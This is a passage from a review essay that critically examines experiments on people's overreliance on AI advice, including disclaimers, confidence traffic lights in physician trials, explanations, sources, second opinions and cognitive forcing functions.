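On the logic questions, the disclaimer group followed more good advice and less bad advice. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice. This ratio was 1.17 with unchanged advice and 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = 0.04). No other intervention improved it significantly on the logic questions, and none did on the jar task. Their main results contain twelve such comparisons, because they scored the jar task by three different standards, so the one significant improvement could well be due to chance.

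If the disclaimer did help, it may be because the task let people check the advice. The same sentence appeared under good and bad advice, so it could prompt people to check but couldn't show them which advice was bad. People can check an answer to a logic question by rereading the question, but a photograph of a jar gives them little to check an estimate against. This explanation fits the results, though Bo and colleagues did not test it. They suggest that the disclaimer added just enough friction to interrupt habitual acceptance.

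In the jar task, leaving the answer unstated had the largest effect, but it made people ignore good and bad estimates alike. Participants may have felt that doing the sum wasn't worth the effort. Relative to the time they took on their first answer, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the group that saw it unchanged. Highlighting made people reluctant to adopt an estimate in full. With highlighting, they adopted 30% of good estimates almost completely, compared with 47% without it.

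None of this significantly improved accuracy. Across all groups, people got 36.0% of the logic questions right alone and 46.1% with advice. If they had given the right answer whenever either they or the advice had it, they would have reached 62.1%. Their average error on the jars hardly changed, going from 45.7% to 47.0%. The best possible choices would have lowered it to 29.0%.

Participants also misjudged their own decisions. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they decided well (p = 0.02). Within individual groups, this difference was significant only for highlighting, the intervention most directly meant to communicate uncertainty. People who saw highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than those who saw it unchanged. The disclaimer group did better in that its members' confidence rose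 less after following bad advice on a logic question than after following good advice.

Highlighting based on token probabilities may be hard to interpret, because a red word can mean that the model had several good words to choose from. Bo and colleagues make this point too, and think that training might help people use such signals. They tested only one crude version, so their experiment doesn't show whether confidence signals work in general.

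Participants answered alone first, which may have made them harder to mislead than people are in daily life, as in other step-by-step experiments. They may also have guessed that the study was about their reliance on AI. They saw only four pieces of advice, in a session that typically lasted under ten minutes.

### Habituation

Habituation is the fading of a warning's effect as people see it repeatedly. In hospitals, a form of it called alarm fatigue leads staff to ignore alarms that are usually false. Putting a disclaimer on every chatbot answer encourages habituation, because users see the disclaimers often and most are unnecessary. Someone who asks ten questions a day sees 3,650 disclaimers in a year, and if the model is right 95% of the time, 19 out of 20 appear under a correct answer.

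Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of their disclaimer may not last. They expect disclaimers to work best for new users, or in tools that people use only occasionally, such as a tutoring chatbot. They cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' overreliance on wrong guidance. They also suggest varying the wording within the conversation, or showing the warning only where errors are frequent. These ideas are sensible, but their experiment could not test them or measure how fast the effect wears off. An experimenter would have to follow the same users for weeks, with wrong answers at a realistic rate, and compare their responses to the first warning and the five-hundredth.

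Warning people once, before they start, and telling them something they don't expect might avoid habituation. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, told writers that the AI had values. The 149 participants, about half from India and half from the United States, wrote two short texts on subjects such as a favourite food or a request for leave. As they typed, GPT-4o suggested sentence completions of up to ten words in grey, which they could accept by pressing a key.

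The researchers asked GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, at least ten times each. The questions covered topics such as the importance of family, work and religion, and the researchers made bar charts of the results to show participants. One group saw the charts before writing. A second group answered the same questions about themselves, then saw the charts. A third group answered the questions and saw their own values next to the AI's. The baseline group saw no charts.

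In the baseline group, 36.4% of the characters in the final texts came from the AI. The share was 23.8% in the group that saw the charts without first answering questions about themselves, a relative drop of about a third. The average drop across the three groups was 20.1%, but only that group differed significantly from the baseline. Its texts were also less alike and contained more personal stories. Showing people their own values alongside the AI's did not strengthen the effect, as Gao and colleagues had expected it would. They speculate that the comparison made the AI seem more like a person and so more trustworthy.

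The drop may be due to when participants answered the questions about their own values. The baseline group answered them before writing, while the group with the significant drop answered them afterwards, so the two groups differed in more than the charts. The drop was not significant in the fairest comparison, which is between the baseline group and the group that answered the questions first and then saw the same simple charts. The statistics also imply that Gao and colleagues treated the two texts by each writer as independent observations, which makes a result look more certain than it is.

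Even if the effect is real, it is an effect on how much AI text people used. None of the suggestions were planted errors, and most were neutral with regard to the values in the charts. Like a disclaimer, the charts could make people warier in general but could not show them which suggestions to refuse. General wariness may be enough when the aim is to keep people's writing their own, but a physician needs to know which recommendation is wrong.

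### Two trials with physicians in Pakistan

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues ran two randomised trials on this problem. The first, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their usual sources.

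Half the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who did not know the participants' groups graded the answers, including the supporting evidence and proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis scored 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

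These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points corresponds to about 23 points on the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was presumably even larger.

Overreliance doesn't explain all of that gap. Physicians in the comparison group had correct advice on the same cases, and some of them probably reached a diagnosis they would have missed alone. A physician who rejected the flawed advice but still failed to find the answer would also lower her group's average. With a group that didn't use ChatGPT, the study could have measured the harm from flawed advice separately from the benefit of correct advice.

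After 20 hours of AI-literacy training, the physicians in the trial were still far from immune to ChatGPT's errors. This is not very surprising, because a course, like a thorough disclaimer, can teach them that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and even what kinds, but not which of the six recommendations in front of them is wrong. The trial doesn't show that such training doesn't work, because every participant had taken the course, and untrained physicians might have done worse.

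In the second trial, the team tried to supply the missing information. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) posted the results in June as a preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time everyone received planted errors in three of the cases. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw what the researchers call a nudge, which combined ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, meant to give physicians a realistic expectation, with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

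The trial's registration, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces under the same title, explains how the team planned to generate the colours. Three models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, would each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the mean of the three ratings would determine the colour:

- Red: the mean is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests.
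- Orange: the mean is at or above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green: all three models give 100%.

Suppose that ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests is 85%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 60% have a mean of about 82%, so the light is red. With ratings of 100%, 100% and 97%, it is orange. Averaging protects against a single overconfident model, since one low rating can pull the mean below the threshold. Green is very hard to reach, and standard warnings remain even when the light is green. If the light were nearly always orange in daily use, physicians might soon stop noticing it.

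The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9 (p = 0.016). The nudge probably helped, but the true effect could be anything from barely noticeable to large. The two trials used different models and different comparison groups, so we can't conclude that the nudge recovered about half of the 14 points in the first trial.

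A fair test of the nudge also has to measure its effect when the advice is correct. The preprint's abstract gives one figure for all six cases, which very different patterns could produce. The treatment group may have scored 15.2 points higher on the flawed cases and the same on the others. Or it may have scored 20 points higher on the flawed cases and 4.8 points lower on the rest, because orange lights discouraged physicians from following good recommendations. Both patterns average 7.6 points when half the advice is wrong. If only one recommendation in ten were wrong, the first pattern would give a gain of 1.5 points and the second a loss of about 2.3.

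The score measures more than whether the final diagnosis was right. According to the copy of the registration at Syfrah (2026), the most accurate final diagnosis earns 18 points and a merely reasonable one earns 9, while each plausible alternative, correct finding or suitable next step earns at most one. A gain of 7.6 percentage points therefore doesn't mean that 7.6% of patients would have avoided a wrong diagnosis.

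The trial was planned for 50 participants, and its registration still listed that figure in March 2026. It enrolled more, which may be a strength, since larger trials are more precise. But the chance of a false positive rises when researchers look at their results before deciding whether to continue. Nothing indicates that this happened here, though the reason for the increase matters because the interval starts at 1.4.

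A harder problem is that the researchers planted the errors deliberately, so the three rating models assessed recommendations that no longer matched what ChatGPT would have written. GPT-5.1 was one of the raters, so it was in effect checking a corrupted version of its own work. Outside the trial, the errors would be ones that GPT-5.1 had made itself. It may be just as confident when rating them, and the other two models may be prone to the same errors. The colours could then distinguish planted errors from correct advice well but natural errors poorly, which would leave physicians who had learned to trust a green light worse off than if they had no light.

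The nudge also combined a traffic light with an accuracy figure, so the trial can't show whether the figure alone would have been enough. The trial was a single proctored session of about 75 minutes, too short to show whether the effect would fade as people got used to the nudge.

This is a single promising trial, and the method has not yet been validated. The evidence is still better than most in this field, because the participants were professionals doing a version of their real work, they were randomly assigned, and the graders did not know who had seen the nudge. The most useful next step would be to repeat the trial with mistakes the model makes unprompted, at their natural rate, and to report the scores for right and wrong advice separately.

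## Explanations, sources and second opinions

A confidence signal can warn users that an answer may be wrong, but an explanation also gives them reasons they can judge for themselves. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this could matter. A 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma arrives at an emergency department with a racing heart. One version of OpenAI's o3 model recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment. Its explanation covered the heart trace and the usual protocol but left out the asthma. A doctor who read it might notice the omission and recall that adenosine can severely narrow the airways of people with asthma. With only the recommendation, the doctor would have less information to judge it by.

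### The argument for explanations

The argument that explanations reduce overreliance has three premises:

- An explanation shows users the reasoning behind an answer.
- If the answer is wrong, users can see a flaw in the reasoning.
- Users who see a flaw reject the answer.

If all this is true, explanations should lead people to reject wrong answers and accept right ones, which a fixed disclaimer can't do. The argument also depends on people reading explanations with some care.

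### Explanations that don't show the reasoning

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by Jingyi Sun, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (how coherent the explanation seems to people) and from utility (whether it helps them do what they want). An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, because a language model writes explanations the same way it writes everything else.

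Kim, Vaughan and colleagues used this to prepare an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). For each of 12 factual questions with two possible answers, they asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. ChatGPT wrote a fluent paragraph defending every one. The reasoning in those paragraphs can't have led to the answers, since the researchers had chosen them. Yet the paragraphs were similar to what ChatGPT wrote when the researchers just asked it the question.

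Many users assume that a model's explanations faithfully describe how it reached its answers. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine took its replies to be at least partly faithful in this sense. Three others, who all knew a good deal about language models, firmly rejected the idea.

Whether it matters that an explanation misrepresents how the model reached its answer depends on what users do with the explanation. Someone who can check every step of a proof doesn't need to know how the model produced it, because that doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. But a doctor is misled if she concludes from an unfaithful explanation that the model took her patient's asthma into account, or that it will reason the same way about her next patient.

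### Flaws that users miss or ignore

Explanations seemed to help in early studies, where people did better with an AI system that explained its answers than they did alone. But in nearly all of these studies, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the system would have done better still without the people. Anything that made people follow it more often would therefore have raised their scores. To remove this advantage, they chose tasks and questions on which the system was about as accurate as an unaided person. It got 84% right when judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and 65% on the law-school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed.

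Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for these three tasks. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of them over showing just the system's answer and its confidence. On the beer reviews, for example, people scored 89% without explanations and 88% when the system also highlighted the words that supported its answer. Explanations tended to make people accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

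People wrote the explanations for the law questions. A study guide supplied the reasons for the correct answers, and one of the researchers wrote an argument of similar tone and length for each wrong answer. If a competent writer can make a decent case for any of four options, a flaw in the reasoning may be no easier to find than the right answer. Book reviews were a partial exception, where most people could spot the system's mistakes unaided. On those mistakes, explanations improved accuracy by 5% over showing the system's confidence alone.

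Kim and colleagues found much the same with text from a language model. In their main experiment, 308 people each answered eight questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. The questions were hard enough that most people in a pilot study had got them wrong. The table shows how often people's final answer matched Theta's.

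| | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. People still scored higher overall with explanations, because agreement rose by 11 points for right answers and by less than five for wrong ones.

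Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which should have been easy to see. When asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Some people did notice such contradictions, since agreement with wrong answers was 83.3% when the explanation was consistent and lower, though still 69.7%, when it contradicted itself.

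The contradictions arose naturally and affected only three questions, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether one would also make people less likely to accept a right answer. Kim and colleagues suggest automatically detecting and highlighting contradictions. This would help people who read too quickly to notice them, but it wouldn't help with explanations that are consistent and wrong.

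### When checking is cheaper than solving

People may accept a flawed explanation because checking it isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) developed this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposing that people weigh the effort of doing the task or checking the AI's answer against the chance of a mistake if they accept it. On their account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it reduces the effort of checking enough. If following the explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, people gain nothing from it and may as well accept the answer.

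Suppose, with invented figures, that a right answer is worth 50 cents to a user and that the model is wrong one time in five. Checking then gains her 10 cents on average, so she should check if the effort is worth less than that to her. If an explanation reduces the effort of checking from 15 cents' worth to 6, she will check answers she would otherwise have accepted blindly. If it reduces the effort only to 12 cents' worth, she will still accept them unchecked. If the task is so easy that checking takes only 4 cents' worth of effort unaided, she will check with or without an explanation.

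Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to pick a maze's true exit from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path through the maze, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. In the first study, with 340 people, explanations reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 squares wide). They made no notable difference in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide, although the researchers had expected an effect in the 25-square mazes. In later studies, people overrelied less when the explanation was easier to follow than a list of directions ("left, up, right..."), and when a correct answer earned them more money.

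These results are good evidence that overreliance is not simply a fixed habit. But a maze is close to the best case for explanations, because a path is much easier to check than to find, and a path that crosses a wall is clearly wrong. Few answers from a language model come with an explanation this easy to check. Exceptions include code that comes with a test it must pass and claims supported by a quotation that users can find in the original document. A patient without medical knowledge, however, has no easy way to check an argument about a diagnosis.

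The account also implies that people have less reason to check a better model's answers. If the model in the example were wrong only once in a hundred answers, checking would save half a cent on average, too little to be worthwhile even with a very clear explanation. It would then be reasonable for people to accept the remaining errors, except where a mistake could do serious harm.

### Sources and evidence

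Unlike explanations, sources let users compare the model's answer with something the model didn't write. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources to a bare answer reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. The rise for right answers was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two effects was (p = 0.002). Sources are therefore one of the few measures that seem to reduce overreliance without making people reject more right answers.

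Chatbots usually explain their answers, however, so the more realistic comparison is between an explanation alone and an explanation with sources. Adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9% and hardly changed agreement with right ones. Whether to leave out the explanation depends on how often the model is right. In the experiment, where Theta was right half the time, sources alone gave the best overall score, at 52.6%, just ahead of explanation and sources together at 51.5%. If people accepted answers at the same rates from a model that was right nine times in ten, they would score about 74% with both and 69% with sources alone.

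People clicked on at least one source in only 25.8% of the cases where Theta provided them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on any, while 45 did so every time. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the question right only 37.0% of the time, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate, compared with 24.2% for people who didn't click. Since people chose whether to click, those who did may have been more careful and might have done better anyway.

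Some of the benefit may have come from the presence of the links alone. Several participants wrote that links made an answer more credible and that missing links were a warning sign. In ordinary use, this could mislead users who don't open the links. Kim and colleagues note that popular tools often make claims that their sources don't support, and sometimes invent the sources.

People look at evidence more often when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI fact-checker's work on eight claims, half of which it got wrong. Two short documents that the system had used were available in boxes on the same page. Participants had five minutes per claim to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Of the 208, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. The 64% is probably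 higher than it would be in everyday use, because the documents were one click away and central to a task that invited people to doubt the AI.

Warren and colleagues showed one group an explanation of the system's verdict, a second group an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third group only the verdict and a percentage. They expected the explanations of uncertainty to reduce overreliance, but reliance did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw explanations of uncertainty used wrong verdicts 32.1% of the time, compared with 39.5% for those who saw ordinary explanations and 35.5% for those who saw none.

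The explanations did reduce how much people read. Participants opened all the documents 83% of the time without an explanation and 55% to 57% of the time with one. An explanation may save effort by summarising the evidence, but users who accept the summary will not find out if it misrepresents the documents. People who trusted the system more also reported using the evidence less, so the people who most need to check the evidence may be the least inclined to do so.

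Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helps people judge an AI's output. That is plausible, but every group had access, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. Participants could also choose to do more research without having to carry it out. At work, someone would have to do that research, and might be more tempted to use the verdict.

The researchers withheld the names of the sources so that participants' opinions of particular outlets wouldn't affect the results. Some participants then treated statistics in a document as a sign that it came from a respectable source, though made-up figures might have impressed them just as much.

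### Reasoning traces and physicians

Physicians should be better than lay people at finding flaws in medical reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. Some worked alone, and others had help from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

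The radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of the radiologists who worked alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points higher than that of those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists recognise when GPT-4 was wrong.

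Their other figures make this doubtful. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. For those who saw little or no explanation, the figure was 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether any explanation given was correct. The reasoning doesn't seem to have made them better at resisting errors. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they agreed with it 94.0% of the time if the reasoning was flawed and 90.8% of the time if it was correct. They may have recognised the right diagnosis on their own and paid little attention to GPT-4's reasoning.

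GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 80% of the cases right, compared with 75% when it gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning therefore had better advice. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, and the advantage remained. But when they looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this leaves out the cases where the model's help mattered most. The experiment is a reason to have models reason step by step, but the benefit may come more from better diagnoses by the model than from better checking by radiologists.

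Yan and colleagues studied a more elaborate kind of explanation, in which users can watch a model search the literature, examine parts of an image and run medical calculators. Three physicians compared o3's reasoning traces with and without tools in 315 cases. They preferred the trace with tools in 84.1% of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines. In a case involving asthma, the version with tools first leaned towards adenosine, then looked up its safety and switched to verapamil.

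The physicians trusted these traces much more often than the model was right. Another language model graded the answers and marked 110 of the 315 from o3 with tools (34.9%) as correct. The physicians rejected 50 of its traces. Even if all 50 led to wrong answers, the physicians preferred the traces behind at least 155 of the 205 wrong answers.

The physicians were better at judging the answers themselves. When they ranked answers from three models by how willing they would be to adopt them, they put o3's first in about 95% of the cases where it was right and 23.9% of those where it was wrong. Yan and colleagues call the second figure over-reliance, but physicians had to rank one answer first in every case, even if all three were wrong. They also only said what they would be willing to adopt, so the study is better evidence about trust than about reliance. Yan and colleagues chose o3 partly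 because newer models hide many of these steps from users, so a physician may no longer be able to inspect them.

### Second opinions from other models

Asking a second model can also expose an error. If the two disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the user can see this without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, they will both be right on 64 questions, disagree on 32 and both be wrong on four. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time, and their disagreements expose 16 of the first model's 20 mistakes.

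Different models may well share mistakes, because they learn from much of the same text. If both models get the same 12 questions wrong instead of four, disagreement exposes only eight of the first model's 20 mistakes, and an answer they agree on is right 86% of the time. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the second opinion exposes none of them. It may also do harm, because it gives a user who doubted the first answer an apparent reason to trust it.

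The user also can't tell from a disagreement which model is right. If she picks one at random whenever they disagree, she will get 80 questions right on average, the same as with one model. The second opinion only helps if she can work out the answer herself or look it up, because she can then focus on the questions where the models disagree.

In a debate, two models are assigned opposite sides. On a yes-or-no question, one of them has to argue for the right answer, so they can't both recommend the wrong one. But they can still share a false assumption. For example, two models debating which dose of Paxlovid a patient should take might both overlook that he is also taking verapamil. A debate can also make a settled question look open and lead people to reject right answers.

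Bansal and colleagues tested something similar to a debate, with a single system presenting both sides. It highlighted the words in a review that supported its verdict in one colour and those that supported the opposite verdict in another. In a pilot study, highlighting both sides led to less overreliance than highlighting one, but it was also less helpful when the system was right. They then had the system highlight both sides only when its confidence was below the median, which covered seven of its eight mistakes on each set of reviews. People became less likely to agree with the system in those cases, as intended, but they still had to work out which side was right, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

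Adding more alternatives may make matters worse. Radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses were the most likely to accept GPT-4's top choice when it was wrong. They gave that diagnosis 63.3% of the time when the explanation was correct and 80.0% of the time when it was not. In three of the seven cases where the top choice was wrong, the right diagnosis was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete and discourages people from thinking of other diagnoses. But GPT-4 made mistakes on different cases depending on the format, which may explain some of the difference.

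The traffic-light trial with physicians in Pakistan comes closer to testing real second opinions, because models from Anthropic and Google helped rate ChatGPT's recommendations. The ratings probably helped, but there was no particular reason for the other models to make the planted errors. The trial therefore can't show how physicians fare when all the models they consult make the same mistake.

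## Making users think before they accept an answer

Explanations and sources only help users who examine them, and many users don't. A cognitive forcing function is a step in an interface that makes users think about a task before they can accept the AI's output. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" makes a doctor pause and consider what else might explain the symptoms. A course on thinking errors has the same purpose, but a doctor may have forgotten the course by the time she needs it, whereas the checklist is in front of her while she decides.

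Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI systems. They start from psychologists' distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. In their view, people seldom analyse each recommendation. They form a general impression of how competent the AI is, then follow it or ignore it out of habit. A better explanation won't change this if nobody reads it closely, and it may even make the AI seem more competent, so interrupting users might work better.

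### Forms of interruption

Designers can interrupt people in several ways:

- Answering first: users commit to an answer of their own, then see the AI's and may change their minds.
- A delayed answer: the AI's answer appears after a pause, during which users may form a view.
- Advice on request: users see no advice unless they ask for it.
- A partial explanation: the interface shows some of the AI's reasoning and leaves users to work out the rest.
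- A check of assumptions: before using the AI's work, users must identify something it took for granted.

Some forcing functions are already common. Most experiments on reliance have people answer before they see the model's advice, so much of the overreliance researchers measure occurs with this forcing function in place. Ordinary chatbots already provide advice on request, since they answer only when someone types a question.

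### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues ran their experiment before ChatGPT existed, using a simulated AI rather than a language model. They analysed data from 199 people in the United States, who looked at photographs of meals online. For each meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour, choosing both from lists of about ten. The AI picked the right ingredient to remove for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was already low in carbohydrates.

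Some people worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation that gave the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. One version also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing functions showed the same suggestion and explanation, but only after people answered the question themselves, waited 30 seconds, or clicked a button. Each person tried two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. The AI was wrong on three of each 12.

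| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong choice removed | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Whole swap right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole swap right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The forcing functions reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% when the researchers looked only at which ingredient people removed. When they counted only people who copied the whole suggestion, including the replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance. Wrong suggestions lowered the share of people who removed the right ingredient from 49% to 8%, and the forcing functions raised it to 27%, recovering less than half of the loss.

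People did no better overall with the forcing functions. Judging from the averages, people using them removed the right ingredient slightly less often when the AI was right (roughly 67% of the time, compared with 72% without them), which nearly cancelled out the gain when the AI was wrong. That drop is small enough to be due to chance. If the drop is real, the forcing functions would make people less accurate overall with any AI that is right more than about 80% of the time.

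The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, but fewer than about 50 people tried each one, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence for this trade-off is mainly a correlation. Trust and preference were lower where people did better on cases the AI got wrong. That may be because effective designs are unpleasant, but people who notice an AI's mistakes also have good reason to think less of it. People rated the forcing functions as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). Their average trust in the AI and their wish to use the system often were only slightly lower, and neither difference was significant.

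The researchers also asked participants how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, and split them into two halves by score. In the half that enjoyed it more, removal of the AI's wrong choice fell from 77% to 57%. In the other half it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. The share who got the whole swap right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11% in the first half and from 3% to 6% in the second. If the remedy mostly helps people who like to think, it may do little for those who most need it.

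However, the gap depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, the share who removed the right ingredient rose by 21 percentage points among people who enjoy effortful thinking and by 17 among the rest. The researchers also analysed the two halves separately, which doesn't establish that the difference between them is real. The people who enjoy thinking liked the forcing functions less than an immediate suggestion, while the others rated both about the same.

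### Checking an AI's plan

Many tools built on language models now show a plan before they produce a long piece of work. Users can catch misunderstandings early by reading the plan, but they may also approve it without much thought. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on such plans with 214 people in the United Kingdom and the United States.

All participants worked through five writing tasks: a library notice, an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, the reorganisation of council minutes and a news summary. Each task came with a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had produced in advance. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans and in the matching drafts. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step and one included irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, completed a check, rated it again and wrote feedback. The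 researchers counted feedback that accepted a flawed plan or draft as overreliance.

The check differed between four groups:

- No check (60 people): they clicked a button marked "Proceed".
- Assumptions (45 people): they chose at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed there, from a list or in their own words.
- What-if (50 people): they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
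- Both (59 people): they did the assumptions check, then the what-if check.

Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions check and highest with the what-if check, and this was the only significant difference between groups (p = 0.008). Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions check reduced overreliance most effectively, but the group that used it did not differ significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". The experiment is therefore evidence that the assumptions check works better than the what-if check, but not that either works better than no check.

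Doing both checks brought no significant improvement over doing one or neither. People rated the combination as the most helpful for writing feedback, but also as more mentally demanding than the assumptions check alone. The overall workload of the tasks did not differ significantly between the groups, so the assumptions check doesn't seem to have made the work noticeably harder.

A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. As printed, it gives the assumptions group the lowest accuracy, at 33%, compared with 42% for both checks, 52% for no check and 58% for the what-if check. This reverses the order in the main results, and the difference between tasks with and without errors is reversed too. A likely explanation is that the statistical model predicted mistakes instead of correct judgements, in which case 33% would be the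 lowest error rate and would favour the assumptions check. One figure in this analysis would then show a significant advantage over no check (p = 0.002), but another comparison of the same two groups gives p = 0.33. Until someone resolves these contradictions, the adjusted results can't be used as evidence for or against the assumptions check.

The researchers also interviewed 12 other people as they worked with each of the two checks and without one. One person skimmed a draft and didn't know where to begin checking it. The assumptions check led this person back to a step of the plan that seemed to rely on information missing from the source material. Others reread the source material or read parts of the plan they had skipped. This is how a forcing function should work, but the multiple-choice options may also have reduced how much thinking people had to do. GPT-4o wrote those options,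 and a list that names an assumption may draw attention to a flaw that the user would not have found alone.

### Withholding reasons and displaying influence

In 2025, Sander de Jong and colleagues tested partial explanations, which withhold some of the AI's reasoning so that users have to reconstruct it. Ghosh and colleagues cite the study among those in which changing explanations reduced overreliance. Partial explanations may have a drawback, because when Bo and colleagues left the AI's answers unstated, people ignored good estimates as well as bad ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account implies that a gap in an explanation should help only if filling it takes little work.

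Welzel and Vincent tried a gentler approach for writing, where there may be no right answer to check. They built an editor that measures and displays how much of an AI suggestion ends up in people's text as they write, but doesn't stop them from copying. Four undergraduates each used it to write three paragraphs on a subject of their choice while thinking aloud, and the display seemed to make them more aware of what they had reused. A test this small can show that the idea is worth pursuing, but not that people would rely on the AI less.

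### Unable or unwilling

A forcing function can only work if people can find the error once they think about it. In the meal experiment, many could. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, only 8% of the people who saw it immediately removed the right ingredient, compared with nearly half of those who answered the same questions without an AI.

Shaw and Nave (2026) studied this with a modern chatbot in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Their three experiments and a small online replication had 1,372 participants in total. Each participant answered seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

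Participants got advice only if they asked for it, and they could ask ChatGPT (GPT-4o) on the same page as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and a tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification.

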